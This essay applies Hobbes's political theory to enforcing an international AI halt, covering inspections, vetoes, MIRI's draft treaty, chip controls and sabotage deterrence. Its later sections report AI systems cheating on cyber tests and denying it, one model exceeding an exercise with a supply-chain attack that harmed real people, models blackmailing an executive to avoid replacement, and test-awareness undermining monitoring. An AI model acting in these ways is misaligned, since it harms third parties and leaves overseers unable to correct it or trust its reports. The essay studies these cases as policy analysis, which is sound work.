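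The gain in Hobbes's test is the benefit the cheat expects, which outsiders can only guess. A government that thinks advanced AI will bring permanent supremacy will expect such a large gain that ordinary sanctions seem minor by comparison, whether or not it is right about the technology.

### Inspectors and the veto

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI overseer. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, check seals and cameras, and report to a board of 35 governments on which nobody has a veto. If the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can cut off technical help, ask for equipment back and suspend the state's privileges as a member. For anything stronger, the board has to go to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise war. A decision there needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the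 five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block it.

In chapter 16, Hobbes says that a group in which each member can veto any decision represents nobody. He adds that its members' opinions and interests differ, so it often becomes, "in cases of the greatest consequence, a mute person", unfit to govern, especially in wartime.

The Security Council does sometimes act. In June 1950 it called on members to help defend South Korea, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, since no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. Both times it had to rely on its members' armies. The UN Charter provided for members to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no member has ever signed one.

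In the illustrative case, suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches but, because of vetoes, the Council punishes only one detected breach in five. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 40, or 7.2, which is less than the gain of 10. Perfect detection would raise it only to 8. For a permanent member, which can veto its own punishment, the expected penalty is zero however good the inspectors are.

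A veto can also end inspections. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin against a rebel-held town. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended the team's work.

Diplomats have found one way around this. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that a complaint from any party to the deal would restore them after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one member could restore the sanctions alone and none could block their return. Hobbes observes that when judges are evenly divided the accused goes free, because by not condemning him the court absolves him. The Iran deal reversed that default, and an AI treaty could do the same, for instance by making chip sales to a member lapse unless the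 council renewed them.

Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. The mechanism got around the veto in the Security Council, but governments still had to apply the sanctions themselves, and Russia and China, two of the most important, refused to recognise or apply them.

### Iraq and Iran

Before 1991 Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. They missed a large secret programme, part of it on a site they were visiting. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors search almost anywhere. These powers came from a military defeat, so they are closer to Hobbes's sovereignty by acquisition than to a treaty among equals.

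Scher and colleagues cite Iraq as a precedent for using force to back inspections, since its obstruction of inspectors led to an American and British bombing campaign in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion that the Security Council had not authorised, although the inspectors had asked for more time. The invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Inspection and sanctions had largely worked, but the invading governments had not believed it. Hobbes says that when two sides dispute a fact, the judge must give credit to a third witness, or the question is "left to force". The inspectors were the third witness in this dispute, but nobody could make the United States accept their evidence.

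In Iran, force has made verification worse. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities, and at a Security Council meeting in October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

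In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has not let anyone inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At a board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*,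 2026).

Both sides are acting as Hobbes would expect when no judge stands over them. In the inequality *p* × *F* > *G*, detection and penalty are independent, but a state that expects its enemies to bomb whatever inspectors find has a reason to keep the inspectors out. An AI agreement that relied on air strikes would have the same problem, since a register of data centres would also be a list of targets.

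### Law that binds without a sword

The European Union is strong evidence against Hobbes's view that agreements need force behind them. It has no army, and no police who could arrest a member state's ministers. Yet governments usually change their laws when the EU's Court of Justice rules against them. The Court could not fine governments until 1993, and first did so in 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day until the country dealt with a rubbish tip in Crete.

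Enforcement of European law depends mainly on national courts. In 1963 the Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch haulage firm's challenge to a higher Dutch customs duty on a chemical from West Germany. It held that private parties could rely on the European treaty in their national courts. A year later it held that European law overrides any conflicting national law. A government that ignores European law therefore has to defy its own judges, which most governments do not want to do.

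Hobbes could answer that those judges have police behind them, so the EU relies on the force of the states it governs. This arrangement fails when a government is prepared to confront its own judges. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a body that disciplined judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission subtracted the money from Poland's EU funds. It also held back tens of billions of euros more until a new government promised to restore the judges' independence. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. A year later the government still had the policy and the bill was still growing, so Hobbes would call the fine a price for breaking the law rather than a punishment.

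An AI treaty would need national courts that enforced it against their own governments. American courts have been reluctant to do this. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States must review the cases of Mexicans on death row who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that Texas did not have to comply unless Congress passed a law, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and would be even less likely to order the government to stop a training run.

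Daryl Levinson, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Law for Leviathan* (2024) that Hobbes was wrong to think a sovereign state cannot be subject to law. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* (2026), a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that Levinson treats international and constitutional law together as "law for states". He thinks both face a problem of settlement, because often nobody has the last word on what a rule requires, and a problem of enforcement, because the state has more force than whoever declares the rule. The US President commands an army and the Supreme Court does not, but Richard Nixon still obeyed the Court's 1974 order to hand over the White House tapes, and the tapes ended his presidency.

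Numerical limits can partly solve the problem of settling disputes. A ban on "dangerous AI" would leave each government to interpret "dangerous", whereas a cap on the computing power used in a training run is hard to misread. For the same reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They still quarrelled over compliance, because seismologists could not measure an explosion's yield exactly.

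The reviewer thinks Levinson concedes too much to Hobbes by judging law by whether it makes people do what they would otherwise not do. The reviewer describes authority as a socially recognised entitlement to make decisions, which works by empowering people. A judge has it without personally using force against the losing side. The reviewer notes that Hobbes himself drew a similar distinction between the promise that obliges people and the fear of punishment that makes them keep it. If the reviewer is right, a finding by AI inspectors could matter even if nobody could punish the offender. Engineers could cite it when they refused to work on a project, and allied governments when they stopped selling chips.

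David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, defends international law from within Hobbes's theory in *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* (2014). Realists, who think states pursue their own interests and should, quote the passage about kings as gladiators as though Hobbes recommended that posture. Dyzenhaus thinks they miss that Hobbes was also asking how the rule of law is possible. He does not rely on cases in which states obeyed international law against their interests, since it is hard to show that the law caused them to act that way. But he points out that the same doubt arises when a state obeys its own domestic law. If domestic law is real despite that doubt, international law can be too.

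In chapter 30 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature and binds sovereigns in conscience. But conscience alone may not be enough to make a government comply with an AI halt. The reviewer quotes the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require only "modest departures" from what they would have done anyway. Agreements on rubbish tips and customs duties fit that description, but a halt would be a much larger departure for a government that expects AI to decide who leads the world.

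Nixon's case is harder to explain, because he had a great deal to lose. A Hobbesian would say that Congress was about to remove him and that soldiers would not have fought for him. But then a president's force depends on what other people are willing to do. Hobbes himself wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, that the power of the mighty "hath no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A sovereign and a treaty body therefore differ less in kind than his talk of swords suggests. They still differ in that soldiers and officials already expect one another to obey their government, while nobody expects an army to obey the IAEA.

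### Exclusion as a punishment

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro of Yale Law School argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that a legal system can work without a police force if it can shut offenders out of the benefits of cooperation. Medieval Iceland had courts and detailed laws but no king, army or police. Its courts could declare a man an outlaw, after which nobody was supposed to feed or shelter him and anyone could kill him without punishment. The World Trade Organization cannot seize goods, but it can authorise an injured country to raise tariffs on the offender. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the UN has since joined.

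One of Hobbes's laws of nature is that people should accommodate themselves to one another. He says that people who cling to things they don't need but others do deserve to be "cast out of society", and compares them to an awkward stone that builders throw away because it takes up more room than it fills. But in chapter 28 he doubts that exile is a punishment. Banished people who keep their property suffer only a "mere change of air". Banishment also makes people lawful enemies of the state that expelled them.

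So exclusion hurts outcasts only as much as they need the society. North Korea left the nuclear treaty, and UN sanctions followed its first bomb test. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not make North Korea stop. An Icelandic outlaw was one man among thousands, whereas the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy and China for about a sixth. Any country that shut one of them out would also hurt itself, and would be tempted to leave the job to others.

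Powerful members can also disable such a system from inside. The World Trade Organization needs consensus to appoint its appeal judges, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. After that, a government that lost a dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. Hobbes warned that an assembly in which every member has a veto often becomes a "mute person", and here the veto left a court unable to act.

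Exclusion would work much better against companies. A developer that lost its chip supplier, cloud provider and access to the American and European markets could hardly train a large model. But the governments that control those things, including the developer's own, would have to agree to withhold them.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed attempt to combine these tools. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

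| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to modify a finished model | Banned |

The ban would cover models that were already ordinary when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

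Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Each country would also update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so small clusters outside the system could do little harm.

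But a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s, worth about $31 million at the same price, could complete a 10²⁴ run in twelve days at full speed, well within the gap between two updates of the register. Inspectors could easily miss the run, so they have to find the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, this is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses. Chips are therefore fairly easy to count as they leave the factory. Those already in use are harder to count, and intelligence agencies would have to help look for them.

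Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, sixteen chips could do in a month what used to take them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, but they would probably have less success than with chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can do such research.

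The draft sets up a technical body to run the inspections and an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Hobbes writes that a representative body with an even number of members is often mute, especially when the number is small, and the Council would start with two. If Washington suspected a hidden data centre in China, it would need China's vote to order a surprise inspection. Hobbes also writes that nobody is a fit arbitrator in his own cause, and that if one party becomes a judge the other must too, so the quarrel goes on. The draft still lets both countries spy on each other by satellite and other means, and forbids either to interfere with the other's monitoring.

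For every other country, the arrangement would look much more like a common power. If the United States and China agreed that Britain or the United Arab Emirates must stop a training run, that country could not resist them for long. The same body would be close to a sovereign over most of the world but a league between its two founders.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and a majority could order an inspection. This is closer to Hobbes's assembly, in which the majority's decision counts as the decision of all. China or the United States could lose a vote about its own data centres, which is a good reason to doubt that either would sign. If the losing country refused to admit inspectors, the council could only call for sanctions or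 recommend that states act.

In both versions, Article XII ("Protective Actions") leaves action to states. If a state has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may use sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the data centre. It must explain its action publicly, limit the harm to civilians, and stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. Countries that have never joined, or have withdrawn, can be attacked too.

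The state that attacks would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but in the consensus version the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Hobbes says that harm without a prior public judgement is "a hostile act", not a punishment, and that harm to people who were never subjects is war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever action it thinks necessary for its safety, and they regard the threat of attack as central to making the agreement work. Their Article XII would limit the right of nature with procedures, but each state would keep that right.

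### Chips as a lever

Chip controls could serve as a penalty that doesn't require bombing. The draft would prevent countries outside the agreement from buying AI chips or the machines that make them. The governments with authority over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, chiefly the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, hold this power.

Chips a country already owns keep working after a cut-off, so the penalty grows slowly, as rivals buy better ones. A government that expected to finish a decisive AI system within a year could ignore the penalty. Each cut-off would also give China another reason to improve its own chips, which would make later cut-offs less effective.

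Hobbes requires a power that compels people "equally" to keep their covenants, and chip controls cannot do that. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply the United States, but Taiwan relies on American protection, and the machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts. If chip controls were the only way to enforce an agreement, only good faith would hold the United States to it. China would then have little reason to comply first, since it would have no assurance that the United States would follow.

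Engineers could give the overseer more direct control. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips, and one version would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence code. An overseer that issued the codes could halt a training run remotely, including on chips already installed. That would come closer than any other proposal to giving an international body force of its own.

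Today's chips, however, have only limited security features, so governments would have to replace or adapt them. A government would also have to let foreigners hold the codes for machines that its armed forces might depend on. If it kept unlocked chips for its armed forces, inspectors would again have to find them.

### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system of deterrence without an overseer. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence by corrupting its training runs, attacking its power supply or, eventually, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments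 announce in advance how they would escalate and build large data centres away from cities.

Sabotage takes away the gain from cheating instead of adding a penalty. In the illustrative case, suppose the secret project costs 5 to build and is worth 15 if it succeeds, so the gain is still 10. If rivals destroy the project whenever they detect it but do nothing else, the cheat either loses 5 or gains 10. It will hold back only if the chance of detection is above two in three, compared with one in four under a penalty of 40. If success would bring a gain of 100, the chance of detection would have to be above 95 per cent. Sabotage does have an advantage when the prize is a decisive lead, because it happens before the winner becomes too powerful to punish.

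When rival states threaten to attack each other's AI projects, each judges for itself when to act. This resembles Hobbes's condition of war, in which people are the judges of their own fears. A rival could mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for supremacy, and no third party would be there to correct it. The threat may also weaken when governments need it most. A country that pulls ahead in AI can use its systems to strengthen its own networks against attack, and advances in training across many sites would leave its enemies with no single facility to target.

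## What the parties get in return

Hobbes would say that members owe an overseer obedience only while it keeps them safe, even if it has the force to stop any training run in the world. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he writes that "the end of obedience is protection", where "end" means purpose, and that the duty to obey lasts "as long, and no longer" than the sovereign's power to protect.

The point was urgent in 1651 because Parliament had executed the King two years earlier, and the new republic had ordered all men to promise to be faithful to it. Royalists wanted to know whether they could honestly make that promise. Hobbes answered that an ordinary subject may submit once the enemy's garrisons control his means of living, because his old ruler can no longer protect him. A soldier must hold out as long as his own army keeps the field and feeds him. Hobbes ends the book by claiming that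 his only purpose was to show people "the mutual relation between protection and obedience". In his account, subjects must also defend in war the authority that protects them in peace.

This rule would let a government abandon an AI overseer that could no longer stop that government's rivals, but not one that had merely cost it money. Governments already behave somewhat like this. West Germany and Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons while American forces protected them. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea, whose government soon began a secret weapons programme and dropped it only under American pressure. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia, but nobody promised to fight for it, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine has still not left the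 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state can keep obeying an agreement after the protection it expected has failed.

Hobbes's subjects can also find a new protector when the old one falls, as the royalists did. If an AI overseer failed to stop a rival state, the overseer's members could likewise submit to the winner, but there might be no one to submit to if it failed to stop a system that nobody controlled.

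### Rivals and outsiders

An overseer's members might want protection from rivals who cheat, from outsiders who misuse AI, and from AI systems themselves.

Cheating is the problem an overseer can do the most about. If its inspections work, each member knows what the others are doing, which is the assurance people lack in the condition of war. But inspections give members no assurance about developers outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

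In a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI lists ways they could undermine it. Members could secretly move research there. A few researchers who emigrated could give a foreign project a large boost, because few people can advance the most capable models. Careless firms abroad could undercut careful ones at home, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. MIRI's main answer is to deny outsiders chips. Chips break down with use and go out of date, so an outsider's stock would gradually lose its value. Hobbes likewise expects a sovereign to defend people against foreigners as well as against one another. But monitoring outsiders costs money, and MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the expense.

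Criminals and terrorists are harder to guard against, because some of the models they could use are already public. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and strip out its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

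Model weights do not wear out as chips do. An overseer that halted all training could not recall copies of weights already released, so attackers would keep those models for good. The halt would at least stop open models from catching up with closed ones, so defenders with access to closed models would keep their lead.

Attackers can also get round the safeguards on closed models. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's December 2025 announcement of the institute's first trends report, testers needed several hours to find a general way past a model's safety rules, up from minutes with the previous generation. That was roughly a 40-fold improvement, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A few hours' work may deter casual attackers, but it would not deter a spy agency.

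None of this would release members from their duty to obey. Hobbes knew that people lock their doors at night even where there are laws and armed officers, and he did not think burglary dissolved the state. An overseer that made AI-assisted attacks rarer would do about as much as a sovereign does against thieves.

### Beasts, madmen and AI systems

Protection from the AI systems themselves is a different problem because the systems are not parties to the agreement. Hobbes says covenants with animals are impossible because animals do not understand speech, and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one. He adds in chapter 26 that there is no law over children or the mad, any more than over beasts, because they never had the power to make a covenant or understand its consequences.

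An AI system does not fit this description, because it can read a treaty, summarise it and explain what would follow from a breach. If understanding speech were enough, a language model could make a covenant.

Recent tests suggest that it is not enough. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had more serious trouble when it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

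*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. In the replications, the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

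People also understand their promises and break them, so Hobbes relies on punishment to keep them honest. It is unclear whether punishment would work on an AI system. In chapter 28, Hobbes says that harm which cannot dispose anyone to obey is an act of hostility, not a punishment. Retraining a model changes it without giving it a reason to obey, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. A threat might influence a system that wanted to go on existing, but it could provoke resistance instead of obedience. In simulated companies that Anthropic's researchers set up in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Fear makes Hobbes's individuals strike first too. A system that reliably kept its word, and had something to lose by breaking it, could perhaps be a party to the contract on Hobbes's terms, but nobody has shown that such a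 system exists.

For now, an overseer has to govern AI systems the way the law governs dangerous dogs, by giving orders to their owners. That works while the owners are in control. Once they lose control, the overseer can't command the system and has to fight it as an enemy, so the overseer has to provide nearly all of its protection before then.

MIRI argues that a single incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of every member. That is true if the project is bound to end in disaster, but risks usually come in degrees. Suppose ten projects each have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, which makes about 9.6 per cent in all. If eight of them stop, the total falls to 2 per cent, so even a partial agreement can give a great deal of protection. But careful developers are more likely to join, and an overseer that attracts only them gives them little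 protection. If the eight that stop had a risk of only 0.2 per cent each, and the two outside have 5 per cent each, the total falls only from 11.2 to 9.8 per cent.

### Whether anyone can tell that a model is safe

An overseer can act in time only if it knows which systems are dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, yet knows how to make advanced AI share human values.

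Evaluators are also finding it harder to see what models are doing. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can block harmful actions before they happen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 2 December, tracks the properties that make this monitoring possible in models awaiting release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

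One difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and suspecting a test sometimes seems to change what they do. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

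This makes good results less informative than bad ones, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. An overseer that followed this advice could sometimes show that a model was dangerous, but would find it much harder to show that one was safe.

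Testing can itself be dangerous. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, reassessed their design, and by October could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An international overseer would collect the most dangerous models from several countries and try to provoke them into misbehaving, so its own laboratory would be among the places that most needed monitoring.

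AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concedes that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices people use to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute advises developers on standards and does not seek to impose requirements on them.

If inspectors cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, an overseer that issues licences will give false assurance. A cap on computing power avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to measure how much a developer uses. That is a good argument for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. But a cap also stops harmless models, and they admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous one.

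Members would also have trouble judging whether the overseer was protecting them. Hobbes's subjects notice when robberies stop, but ten years without a catastrophe could mean either that the overseer had prevented one or that the danger had never existed. Governments that had given up ten years of growth would be tempted to conclude that there had been no danger.

### Who pays and who is saved

In *Leviathan*, the same people who give up their rights gain safety in return, so Hobbes can recommend the contract to each of them without asking anyone to be generous.

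An agreement among AI developers would be very different, because developers would give up profits and the freedom to choose their own research, while nearly all the people they saved would have signed nothing. A developer with 5,000 employees employs fewer than one in a million of the people a global catastrophe would kill. MIRI says firms outside its agreement stand to make huge profits if they succeed but would never have to pay for the damage if a superintelligence killed everyone. The same is true of firms inside it. Self-interest gives a developer a good reason to want its rivals restrained, but a much weaker one to want the public safe. If developers wrote the contract themselves, they would probably address the dangers they pose to one another and neglect those they pose to the public.

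Hobbes's theory would give the neglected public no grounds for complaint. In chapter 15 Hobbes distinguishes injury, which is the breach of a covenant, from damage. If a master tells his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant does not, the stranger suffers the damage but the master suffers the injury, because the servant had promised the stranger nothing. Similarly, if OpenAI broke an agreement with Google and people in Kenya died in the resulting accident, OpenAI would have injured only Google on this account. Modern law gives outsiders more protection. Since 1999 English law has allowed them to enforce some contracts that benefit them, and victims of negligence can sue without a contract.

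The public might also owe the developers something. Hobbes argues in chapter 30 that taxes are the wages of those who hold "the public sword". Life is equally dear to rich and poor, so each owes the same for its defence, though the rich may owe more on behalf of the people who serve them. On that reasoning, everyone made safer by a halt should share its cost, not just a few companies' shareholders. MIRI takes a small step in this direction by proposing paid positions in safer research for people who used to develop AI. But a government does not normally pay a factory to stop poisoning a river. Developers already live under governments, so they are free to endanger the public only as far as the law allows, whereas in the condition of war others would have to persuade them to give up their right to everything.

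When states are the parties, most of this mismatch disappears. If the United States signed an agreement, Americans would bear the cost in slower growth and would be among those it protected. Hobbes's test of representation is easy to pass, since he thinks anyone who lives openly under a government's protection has submitted to it. By this test, China's government would represent its people as fully as America's does, whether or not it held elections. Readers who think representation requires a vote will be less satisfied.

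Even on Hobbes's generous test, some people would have no say. In one version of the draft agreement, only the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population, would sit on the council at first, and they would set limits that bound everyone else. Other countries could join, but an Indian or a Nigerian would live under rules that neither their government nor anyone they had authorised could change. The rules would make them safer from a runaway AI system, but might also make them poorer.

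People who are seriously ill might lose most from a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial uses of AI, which could include medicines. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Removing a risk that large would save 800 million lives on average, which would justify more than a thousand years of delay. If the risk were 0.01 per cent, removing it would justify about sixteen months. A government can make this calculation for its people as a whole, but a patient with a year to live cannot gain much from safety in ten years' time. On Hobbes's own reasoning, which starts from each person's wish to go on living, that patient has little reason to agree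 to a halt.

People who are not yet born cannot consent, although they have the most at stake in whether humanity survives. Hobbes allows guardians to act for children, and a government could claim a similar role for future generations. But the guardians would be living people, who would have a conflict of interest because a halt to AI development would make them poorer.

A halt would also do little for people whose main fear is their own government. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course. An overseer that kept the peace among states could leave each state free to use existing AI to surveil its citizens.

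### Commodious living

People want more than safety from Hobbes's contract. He names three passions that incline them to peace: fear of death, desire for the things "necessary to commodious living", and hope of getting those things by their own industry. An overseer that offered only safety would appeal to just the first.

Nuclear controls offered states benefits in return for accepting limits. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of that proposal. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. The agency still helps poorer members with work such as cancer treatment and pest control.

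The bargain had two weaknesses. First, civilian technology can help a country build a bomb. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Second, countries outside the treaty sometimes got the reward anyway. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which gave it much of what other countries had joined the treaty to get.

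The AI proposals make a similar offer. Under MIRI's plan, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. Outsiders could not sell their AI services to members. Scher and colleagues also mention "security" as a benefit of joining. If that meant stronger members would defend weaker ones, the arrangement would be closer to Hobbes's exchange.

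AI is easier to share safely than a reactor in one respect, because members can use it without possessing it. A hospital in Ghana can send questions to a model in a monitored data centre abroad without holding the weights or the chips. The overseer can then cut off a member that cheats, whereas Canada could not take back India's reactor. But a health service that relied on computers under American or Chinese control would give those governments new power over the country. Remote access would also leave out part of what Hobbes describes, since he thinks people hope to earn a comfortable life by their own work.

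The benefits offered for joining may not be worth much. Anyone can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the best, so access to existing AI is a weak reason to join. Computing power would be a stronger one, especially if the coalition had cut off other supplies. The most attractive benefit would be new and better models, but the agreement forbids them.

The overseer's reason for giving benefits would also matter to Hobbes. In chapter 28 he says that what a sovereign gives a subject out of fear is not a reward but a "sacrifice", and that it encourages "further extortion". North Korea's 1994 nuclear deal fits this description fairly well, since it promised two modern power reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil to a country that had just threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An overseer that paid a government to close a dangerous AI project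 would similarly encourage other governments to start one in the hope of being paid.

The coalition could avoid this by giving the same benefits to every member, including those that could never have built a dangerous system. Hobbes offers some support for this approach, since he says that the laws, not private charity, should provide for people who cannot support themselves through no fault of their own. He considers this a duty of the sovereign, whereas MIRI presents help for poorer countries mainly as an inducement to join. The coalition would have less reason to keep up that help once everyone it needed had joined.
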